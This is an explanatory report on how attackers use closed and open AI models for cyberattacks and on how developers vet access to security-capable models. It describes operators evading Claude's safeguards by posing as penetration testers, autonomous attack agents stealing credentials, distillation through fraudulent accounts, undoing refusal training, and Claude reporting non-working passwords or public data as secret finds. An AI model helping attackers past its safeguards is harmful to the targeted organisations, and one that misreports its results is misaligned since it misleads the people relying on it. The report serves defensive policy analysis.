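The group had then used Mythos Preview regularly for two weeks, though reportedly never for cybersecurity. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", or computer systems that a supplier used for its work with Anthropic. It had found no sign that the activity reached beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems.

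The claim of harmless use relies on the word of someone who knew the group. It is plausible, since people planning attacks would have had little reason to give a journalist a demonstration. If true, it also helps explain how the access lasted two weeks, because filters for dangerous security requests would not flag ordinary requests from an apparently approved user. Anthropic may have had its own suspicions, but according to the public record, a journalist's source exposed the group.

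The unauthorized users gained access without breaking into Anthropic or exploiting a flaw in the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* faults restricting a model through suppliers' environments instead of through technical controls. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident "was bound to happen" because so many people had access. Anthropic had admitted about 40 companies, and he estimated that thousands of their employees could probably use the model.

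Lindner went further and said that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. The group's access doesn't prove this, because the group had a member with working credentials, and a foreign intelligence service would have needed to recruit, deceive or hack someone in a similar position. But the thefts at Trenchant show that such people can be found even in companies that screen their staff carefully, and a service that got in this way would have kept it secret.

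Developers forbid users to share accounts, but a contractor could still break that rule to show a model to friends. Curiosity or a desire for status is enough of a motive, and a check of the contractor's criminal record or finances would not reveal either.

### What attackers have done with closed models

In November 2025, Anthropic described the first well-documented case of a state using a closed model to run attacks. The company had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

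The operators claimed to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. They had built a system that directed Claude, one task at a time, to map the target's network, look for weaknesses, write code to exploit them, collect passwords and sort the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

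Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts as it identified them and told the affected organisations. As is usual with false accounts, the company could read the requests and shut the operation down, but only after several break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic's description of the operation is the only detailed one, because nobody else could see the conversations.

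By 2026, attackers were routinely using closed AI models. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that state-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had come to rely on language models for researching and targeting victims, and that Google had repeatedly shut down attempts to misuse its Gemini model. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use. Its 16 November edition reports that attackers are increasingly going beyond simple prompts and setting up teams of AI agents that work by themselves. According to 龙's summary, Anthropic's latest quarterly report on misuse found people in more than 20 countries, including the United States, Britain and Yemen, trying to use Claude for malicious purposes.

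In September, Google described a criminal case in which an attacker already inside a company's cloud systems built a set of agents from an AI coding chatbot and some written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). They also fixed their own technical problems, work that a person would normally have to do.

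Symantec's decoy, which posed as an unprotected AI service, caught something similar at an earlier stage. The operators of an attack agent sent it their full working instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. The agent was to look for new targets, break in through common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone. Symantec's researchers stressed that the borrowed model would plan and run the attack as well as answer questions. Because the decoy had no model behind it, the instructions are good evidence of what the operators wanted but not of how well the agent works.

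None of these attackers is known to have used a closed model to find a zero-day. In the espionage case, Claude found weaknesses in the targets' own systems and wrote code to exploit them, but Anthropic did not report a new flaw in any widely used product. The agents in Google's September case collected credentials, and the agents in Symantec's case were meant to attack common web software with ready-made tools. Attacks like these exploit known flaws, careless settings and stolen passwords, and models make that work faster and cheaper.

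It isn't always clear whether an attacker has found a new vulnerability or used a known one. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, in which the operator named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to the organisation's database (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Programmers have known about this type of mistake for decades, but possibly nobody had noticed this particular one. Such a flaw is much easier to find than a new one in Chrome, and it is useful against only one victim.

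One of the forum posts that Bitsight collected suggests that some criminals are also trying more ambitious work. In it, someone showed an AI agent examining a program without its source code, finding a memory flaw of the same general kind as Parcel's and drafting a plan for an exploit. However, a plan is far from a dependable exploit, and people on these forums like to show off.

Attackers may have used closed AI models to find zero-days even though no case has been confirmed. When an attacker uses a zero-day, investigators can recover the exploit but usually can't tell whether a person or a model found the flaw. Only the model's provider could know, and it would have to recognise that a search was hostile even though it looked like any other bug hunt, then connect it with an attack that might come months later from somewhere else. The lack of confirmed cases is probably due partly to this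 difficulty and partly to attackers having little reason to try, since many of them don't need zero-days.

### The British assessment of November 2026

In a post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attribute the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September to "agentic offensive frameworks" (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). These programs let an AI model plan and carry out a break-in using ordinary hacking tools. Developers wrote them for security teams that test their own organisations' defences. Martin reports that the one attracting most attention was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

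The officials describe attacks that try each of a victim's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some caused outages and others let the attackers in. According to the post, the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run, but their tools don't let a typical attacker do anything that was previously out of reach. The frameworks are also noisy, so the attacks are easy to detect, although the officials warn that later versions may be quieter. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

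Two months earlier, the agency's view had been different. On 21 September Dave Chismon, one of the three authors, predicted that attacks would grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that attacks had not yet risen to match the record number of patches. Early in November the agency's head, Richard Horne, still called an unprecedented rise a "real prospect" for the coming months. The statements are compatible, since AI-assisted attacks can increase markedly without keeping pace with the number of flaws that software makers are fixing. But the agency has published no count, so outsiders can't tell whether "marked" means a tenth more or three times as many.

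The agency's annual review is more cautious about the longer term. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but "highly likely" to make them faster, more efficient and able to work at greater scale. In British intelligence reports, that phrase means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

In explaining why attacks have become so cheap, the officials mention both open models and resold access but don't estimate how much each contributes. This is the most important gap for anyone deciding how tightly to control accounts. CrowdStrike follows dozens of groups that hand decisions to AI agents, and Loui said that older, freely available models such as China's DeepSeek work well enough for many of them, which suggests that open models contribute more. If most of the attackers in the British figures use models like that, closing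 every stolen and resold account would barely reduce the number of attacks. It would do more to stop attackers from finding new flaws, because the strongest closed models are better at that than older models.

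## Open, copied and stolen models as substitutes

An attacker who runs a model on their own computers doesn't need an account that a provider could close, and nobody else reads their requests. The easiest way to get such a model is to download one whose developer has published the weights. An AI company can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, and a thief could copy the closed model's weights. How far these routes undermine account controls depends on how good the resulting model is at security work and how long the attacker has to wait for it.

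### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for each major open-weight release as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

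The index isn't a security test, and a model can do much better on one than on the other. Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3's security skills and found it well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

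The most detailed measurement of how far open-weight models lag on security tasks is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer. It covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from what a data analyst might manage to what takes an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was first to complete, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models it tested in 2025.

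AISI is less confident in the simulated network result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model that stalls halfway through a network may lack the security skill for the next step, or it may just be bad at following a long plan.

In June, the best open-weight model matched Opus 4.6, a closed model from just before the big jump in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 almost never managed to exploit the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview usually could. AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. If the seven-month lag held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview by early November, which is when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is still unclear whether K3.1 Pro matches it, and testing K3.1 Pro on The Last Ones would give better evidence than the general index does.

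Open-weight models are also cheap. A long run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices for their own services. An attacker who wants privacy has to buy hardware or rent it from a company that doesn't look closely at how it's used. Built-in refusals barely hindered AISI's testing.

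### Removing hacking from the training data

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to make the model of that name less useful to attackers before releasing it. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. For the open release, it removed the security material and exercises but kept the ordinary programming.

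Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the security material. Each task used a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run commands the model chose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

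The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3, and the removal lowered it by fewer than ten. Ordinary programming skill seems to account for most of the remaining gain, which would make it hard to build a model that is excellent at code but very poor at exploits. Moonshot may also have missed some security material, since it is hard to separate from a large collection of code and discussion about code.

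Users who have the model's weights can try to train the missing ability back in. This is harder if the relevant material was removed from training than if the model was only taught to refuse. A model that refuses still has the ability, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo refusal training easily. A model that never learned something has to be taught it, which takes suitable examples, people who know how to train models, and enough hardware for a model with almost three trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Most criminals have none of these, but an intelligence service or a contractor with its own exploit researchers could have all of them, and old exploits make good training examples. Nobody appears to have published a test of how much of the ability retraining would restore, so the ten-point reduction is best read as a limit on people who use the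 model without retraining it.

Even they can use a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test, more than the trimmed Kimi. A developer achieves little by limiting its own model while people can download a rival's for free.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of what any model can do in security, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story that ChinaTechNews reposted. The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and argued that open weights help organisations inspect old software that nobody else looks at. The comparison with closed models comes from an internal test that outsiders can't repeat. Still, few developers have published a with-and-without comparison of this kind, and the result makes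 Moonshot look less successful than a vaguer announcement would have.

### Did small public models find the same flaws as Mythos?

Within days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two security companies reported that models anyone could use had reproduced some of its findings. If the companies were right, restricting access to Mythos Preview kept very little from attackers.

Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells AI-based flaw-finding, wrote in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap open-weight models had "recovered much of the same analysis". All eight models tested detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge. Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

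However, the models did not have to search for these flaws, because AISLE first "isolated the relevant code" (quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos*) and gave them only that. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' case, adds that the prompts included hints about what kind of flaw to look for. Under these conditions, most of the models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only one recognised the OpenBSD flaw.

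Many programming students would spot the mistake in Parcel if they were given only the twelve lines that copy the file's name and told that lengths can be a problem. Someone given the whole program must also decide what to ignore. Suppose Parcel has 5,000 functions (small blocks of code), one of them flawed, and a model wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Across the whole program, it would report about 100 false flaws along with the real one, and someone would have to check them all. A test that uses only code known to be flawed can't measure this false alarm rate.

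The security company Semgrep ran a harder test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave three leading closed models and two open-weight ones the entire file that contained a flaw, as Anthropic's researchers had done with Mythos Preview. The models identified the two flaws in the test only when given what Semgrep called "extremely revealing hints". Two flaws are a small sample, and a system that runs thousands of attempts might have succeeded where a few attempts failed. But the result fits the experience of security researchers, who find it much easier to confirm a flaw than to discover one.

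The second company, Vidoc Security, used stronger models. Its paper *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws that software makers had already patched. Both models are closed, and "public" here means that any customer could use them, so the results don't show what an attacker without an account can do. According to a summary of the paper, the models reproduced the flaws in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and Botan, a cryptography library, but only partly reproduced those in FFmpeg and wolfSSL. Vidoc also started from programs it knew contained a serious flaw, an advantage that a real searcher doesn't have. It concluded that the building blocks were available outside Anthropic's programme, but that using them reliably was still the hard part.

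Fort's argument is stronger than his experiment. He argues that the system around a model, with its tools, checks and expert knowledge, matters more than the model itself. AISLE has since pointed to a FreeBSD release in which the project credited AISLE and Anthropic with three catalogued flaws each. A team of experts with a well-built system can evidently match Mythos Preview in some cases, but such teams were already dangerous before it. Mythos Preview alarmed people because engineers with no security training used it to get a working exploit overnight, and neither replication tested anything like that. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, also treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities, because a model may be good at the first but unable to do the second.

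Attackers do get very revealing hints when a software maker publishes a fix, which happens often. Firefox's developers work in the open, so a security fix can appear in the public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from 29 October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from the victim. The fix showed the model where to look, much as AISLE had done, and Moonshot's test also supplied a hint.

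Open-weight models can already turn a known flaw into an exploit, and no restriction on closed models will stop that. Public tests provide much weaker evidence that open-weight models can find well-hidden new flaws by themselves, but most of those tests date from April, and the models have improved a good deal since.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. It becomes a way around access controls when the teacher belongs to someone else who has forbidden distillation.

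The company that wants the copy already has a student, a model that can read and write but is weaker at, say, programming. It sends a large number of programming problems to the teacher, the model being copied, through ordinary accounts and saves the answers, including any working shown. It then discards the bad answers, which is easy for programming because software can run the code and test whether it works, and trains the student to produce the rest. The student doesn't get the teacher's weights and may have a quite different design, but it learns to respond as the teacher would to similar problems. If the training problems are varied enough, it learns to handle new ones too.

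The student model learns only from the teacher model's outputs. If the teacher refuses to write exploits, the training data collected from it contains refusals instead of exploits. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable, because a finished answer often doesn't show how the teacher reached it.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax conducted more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks the figures down:

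| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming and directing tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use and programming |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies bought access from commercial resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could get through in a few weeks, so a single account would not have stood out. The companies could also afford the collection. At ten cents an exchange, a guess that is high for short answers and low for long programming sessions, it would have cost $1.6 million.

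None of the three was reported to be seeking hacking skills. But Moonshot found that training on code also produced exploit ability, so a student model that learns programming from a closed model may learn some security work without being trained on any exploits.

The White House later made a similar accusation about a newer model, Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to improve it. The Decoder sees some support for this in K3's results, since the model did well on popular benchmarks and badly on exploits. Distillation could produce that pattern if Fable had refused the security questions, but so could a company's decision to work on other things first. About three months after K3's release, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's further-trained version of the same model, solved more than twice as many exploit tasks, even with the security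 material removed. If K3 was a partial copy of Fable, Anthropic's refusals delayed the transfer of security skills by about three months at most.

Distillation is beyond most attackers. A criminal group can collect a model's answers, but it would also need a strong student model and the means to train it, so it would do better to download a model that somebody else has already trained. The groups that can distil are AI companies and the states behind them. Everyone else benefits when one of those companies publishes the resulting model, as DeepSeek and Moonshot regularly do.

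### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets all of the model's capabilities and can train away its refusals, as with an open-weight model.

A thief would need more than the weights to run a stolen model, and Moonshot published much of what else is needed when it released Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the weights came with code that runs the model's core calculations quickly, software that passes work between chips, tools for operating many AI agents at once, and a technical report explaining the design. Someone who stole only the weights of a closed model would have to reconstruct all this. A good AI laboratory could probably do so, but a ransomware gang would struggle. An intruder who reached the weights might also be able to take the software.

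Attackers also need hardware to run a model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as suitable. These chips are among the most advanced on sale, and the United States restricts their export to China. This makes them harder to get there, but not impossible. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and a security service needs far fewer of them to run a model than a company needs to train one.

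Large models are harder to steal over a network unnoticed because their weights take longer to copy. Stored at half a byte per parameter, a model as big as K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which would take 31 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second. A developer that limits how much data can leave the systems holding the weights, and sets alerts for unusual activity, has a fair chance of noticing the theft. An insider with a portable drive, like Williams at Trenchant, could copy the weights without using the network.

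*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known attempt to say how much protection is enough. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professional hackers attacking opportunistically. The third should stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders. The fourth should stop routine operations by the leading state hacking services, and the fifth should stop their highest-priority operations, which have up to 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged that nobody could reach the fifth level at the time and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

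The levels rank attackers largely by people and money, which was a reasonable guide to skill in 2024 but is less reliable now. A small group with a strong model can attempt work that RAND would have expected only from a better-funded group. The Astra models, for example, carried out cheap, unaided break-ins on AISI's hardest simulated network, though that is some way from stealing weights. A developer that met the third level in 2024 therefore can't assume it still does.

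Cathedral, a security start-up, demonstrated this to Anthropic in October 2026. Its AI agents found a way into the company's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). The researchers reached data in the sales, human resources and IT systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal Slack messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It also said that the researchers had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

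Anthropic evidently keeps its weights where a break-in to its office systems doesn't expose them, as a developer should. But the data Cathedral reached would help someone plan a longer operation. Pay records and chat messages can reveal who works with the weights, who is unhappy and who has just turned down an offer, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose whom to approach. Cathedral reported what it had found, but a hostile group would have stayed in the systems, as the intruders at F5 did for at least a year.

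No public report documents the theft of weights from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The closest well-known case is the leak of Meta's first Llama model. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online, where they have remained. The absence of a known theft is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen a model would have strong reason to use it secretly, and the developer would have no requests to examine. But the weights of a leading model would also be worth a great deal to a competitor, and a copy in wide use would be hard to hide. A secret theft by one intelligence service is therefore much more plausible than a stolen model that has spread widely without anyone noticing.

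### Cost, delay and reversibility

| Route | What the attacker needs | Delay behind the closed model | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Rented computing power, from about a dollar for a long run | Four to seven months on security tasks in mid-2026 | Nothing, once people have downloaded it |
| Distillation | Millions of exchanges, a strong model to train and the staff to train it | Time to collect the answers and train, probably months | It can close the accounts, but the student keeps what it has learned |
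| Theft of weights | A break-in or an insider, then advanced chips and the software to run the model | None, and the model may not even be public yet | Nothing, unless it catches the thief before the copy leaves |

An open-weight model is the easy choice for most attackers because it costs almost nothing and carries no risk of arrest. Its half-year lag behind the newest models hardly matters to a criminal who makes money by breaking into unpatched servers, but it does matter to someone hunting for zero-days, because defenders with a newer model may find and fix the same flaws first.

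Theft is the only one of these routes that removes the delay, so it should appeal most to a state that can't wait and can't build a comparable model itself. The case for theft is less clear for China, whose AI companies are a few months behind the leaders. Gaining those months would have to justify the expense and diplomatic risk of a major operation against an American company. Theft becomes more attractive if the gap grows or if American developers hold back their strongest models for longer. A country without such companies, like North Korea, has more to gain but would find it harder to run a stolen model.

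Even if a developer detects and closes thousands of fraudulent accounts, the answers already collected through distillation can be used to train a model whose weights anyone can download. Stopping distillation early may therefore make attackers who rely on free models wait longer for better ones, as well as protect the developer's business. The length of that delay is hard to estimate because nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much of their progress came from copying. Moonshot attributes its latest gains to a large increase in training, which American companies cannot prevent by closing accounts.

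## Vetting who may use a model with fewer cyber restrictions

A developer can release a closed model in two versions, one for everybody and one for people it has checked. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which share an underlying model. Any customer can use Fable, but its safeguards block security work that would also help an attacker. Mythos has fewer of these safeguards, and only approved users can query it directly. Someone who lies to open an ordinary account gets only Fable, so keeping attackers from querying Mythos directly depends largely on how well Anthropic checks Mythos applicants.

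### What approval changes

The two kinds of cyber safeguard are filters and built-in refusals. Filters are easier to relax because a developer can switch them off for individual customers. Refusals are part of the model's weights, so reducing them takes more training and produces a separate model.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a proof of concept for the flaw. With the filters relaxed for an approved user, the same model wrote one and ran it in a test setup, but refused to use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, agreed to do so. The request didn't show whether the user owned the website, so the developer has to know something about the user beforehand.

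In August 2026 OpenAI introduced two levels of approval under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue relaxes the filters on OpenAI's general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version complied with a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Blue approval completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red approval, completed 95.0%.

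For the riskiest requests, Blue approval made almost no difference. Approval helps with work such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works, which the filters can also block. Keeping someone out of Red improves security much more than keeping them out of Blue, because OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one operating system, each of which could give an intruder more control.

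The Red model can do more mostly because it refuses less, not because it is more skilled. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark, but Sol with Blue approval did best on the harder ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 steps. The difference in skill may be growing. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the November model of that name as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws, and says OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

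Developers can also let people use a model's results without giving them direct access to it. Since 21 August, business customers of Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's code for flaws, have been able to run its scans on Mythos 5. They get a list of findings with suggested fixes, but can't ask Mythos for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a hostile user can try to steer the model. That seems right, though a finding can be dangerous by itself. If Parcel's code were public, a list of its unfixed flaws would be as useful to an attacker as to Parcel's maker. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns, and the arrangement's safety depends on customers scanning only their own code.

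### Matching the model to the defender

Policy researchers call this differential access, which means shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. They distinguish three approaches. A developer can promote access by making a model widely available and helping defenders adopt it, for example with grants or early releases. It can manage access by giving users different amounts of the model's ability depending on who they are. Or it can deny access by default, so that only a few selected defenders get the model, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments.

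How freely a developer should give access depends first on what the model can do. One scale rates security skill from 0 (none) through 2 (apprentice) and 4 (expert) to 6 (a well-funded state). The developer should use the model's highest score in any skill. A model that scores 2 at analysing malware and 5 at writing exploits counts as a 5, since an attacker would use it for exploits. Promoting access suits models at the low end, while denial by default suits a model that would let a small gang do what only states could do before, or that finds flaws too fast for the usual disclosure process to handle.

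Safeguards reduce what a user can get a model to do, so two versions of the same model can call for different approaches to access. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", but ordinary customers can use it with standard safeguards. That version belongs much lower on the scale as long as the safeguards hold. If attackers can defeat them, OpenAI has in effect promoted access to a model when it meant to manage that access.

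Which defenders get access first depends on their maturity and importance. Maturity covers how well an organisation protects its own systems and whether it has people who can use the model. Importance depends on how many others would suffer if attackers broke into its systems. The maker of a phone operating system usually scores high on both, and each fix it makes protects hundreds of millions of people, so it should be among the first to get a powerful model.

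A water company is important too, but it may run equipment from the 1990s and employ nobody who has worked with AI. Giving it an unrestricted model would achieve little and would create another poorly secured account that attackers could steal. The company would benefit more if the security firm that monitors its network had the model. An independent bug hunter doesn't run critical systems, but she can find flaws in widely used software. There are many people like her, and a developer can't easily oversee them, so they would probably be the first to lose access if models suddenly became more dangerous.

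### From fifty partners to open applications

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it denied access by default and made exceptions for roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 more on 2 June, in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By 2 June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

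A selection rule like this favours the most important users and leaves out nearly everyone else. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced security tools. It also said that it lacked safeguards good enough for Mythos-level abilities to go on general sale, and that, as far as it knew, so did every other developer. Its first attempt at general sale was Fable 5, which blocked dual-use work (work that serves both attack and defence).

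In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and opened it to thousands of developers. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasts this with Anthropic's short list of companies. In May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber more narrowly, as a limited preview for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, and offered most security teams the ordinary GPT-5.5 with relaxed filters. It released the full version in June, still only to selected defenders.

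The two companies' schemes have since become more alike. On 6 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access, all including Mythos 5.1, and invited security teams to apply. Before that, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it had offered Mythos to the Glasswing partners, while a separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted users fewer blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models. Under the new tiers, organisations could get Mythos without being among the most important in the world, but they had to prove who they were.

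Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced help for defenders who would gain little from a model alone. A programme for critical infrastructure sends engineers to work on site with the models, and open-source projects can sign up for regular free scans. This is close to what the water company needs, because it gets the results without hiring anyone to produce them.

OpenAI meanwhile tightened access to its top tier. In August it had described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals, but by the end of November individuals could apply only for Blue. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November, went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern about what attackers could do with it.

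### The tiers in early December 2026

The table shows the terms that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed on 2 December 2026 and that OpenAI listed on 30 November. Both companies change these terms often. The models column lists only models that run with fewer safeguards in that tier.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Evidence | User limit | Models | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
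| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, plus registration details for an organisation, and a description of the work | None by default; an individual's approval covers one person | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Two days (target) |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, development of exploits and attack tools | Organisations | As above, plus proof of security work, such as an accreditation or certified testers | 75 | Same | Two weeks (target), but currently longer |
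| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow | 25 | Same | No target; the US government takes part |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Sorting vulnerabilities, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Adults and organisations | Identity check for individuals; organisations may have to describe their work and skills | None stated | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models | None stated |
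| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations | Organisation-level review of identity, skills and intended use | None stated | The Blue models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | None stated |

Anthropic's tiers all include the same models and differ in how much the safeguards block. OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models they include. An individual can therefore get Anthropic's strongest model with some of its blocks removed, while OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for anyone without Red approval. It is hard to say which company is stricter in practice, because a weaker model that refuses little may help an attacker more than a stronger one that still refuses to write exploits, and neither company has published a test comparing the two schemes.

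At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage and mass destruction of data. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose, but few attackers will state one. Approved organisations can also use Claude through Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, with more restrictions on Amazon's, but Anthropic still decides whether to approve them.

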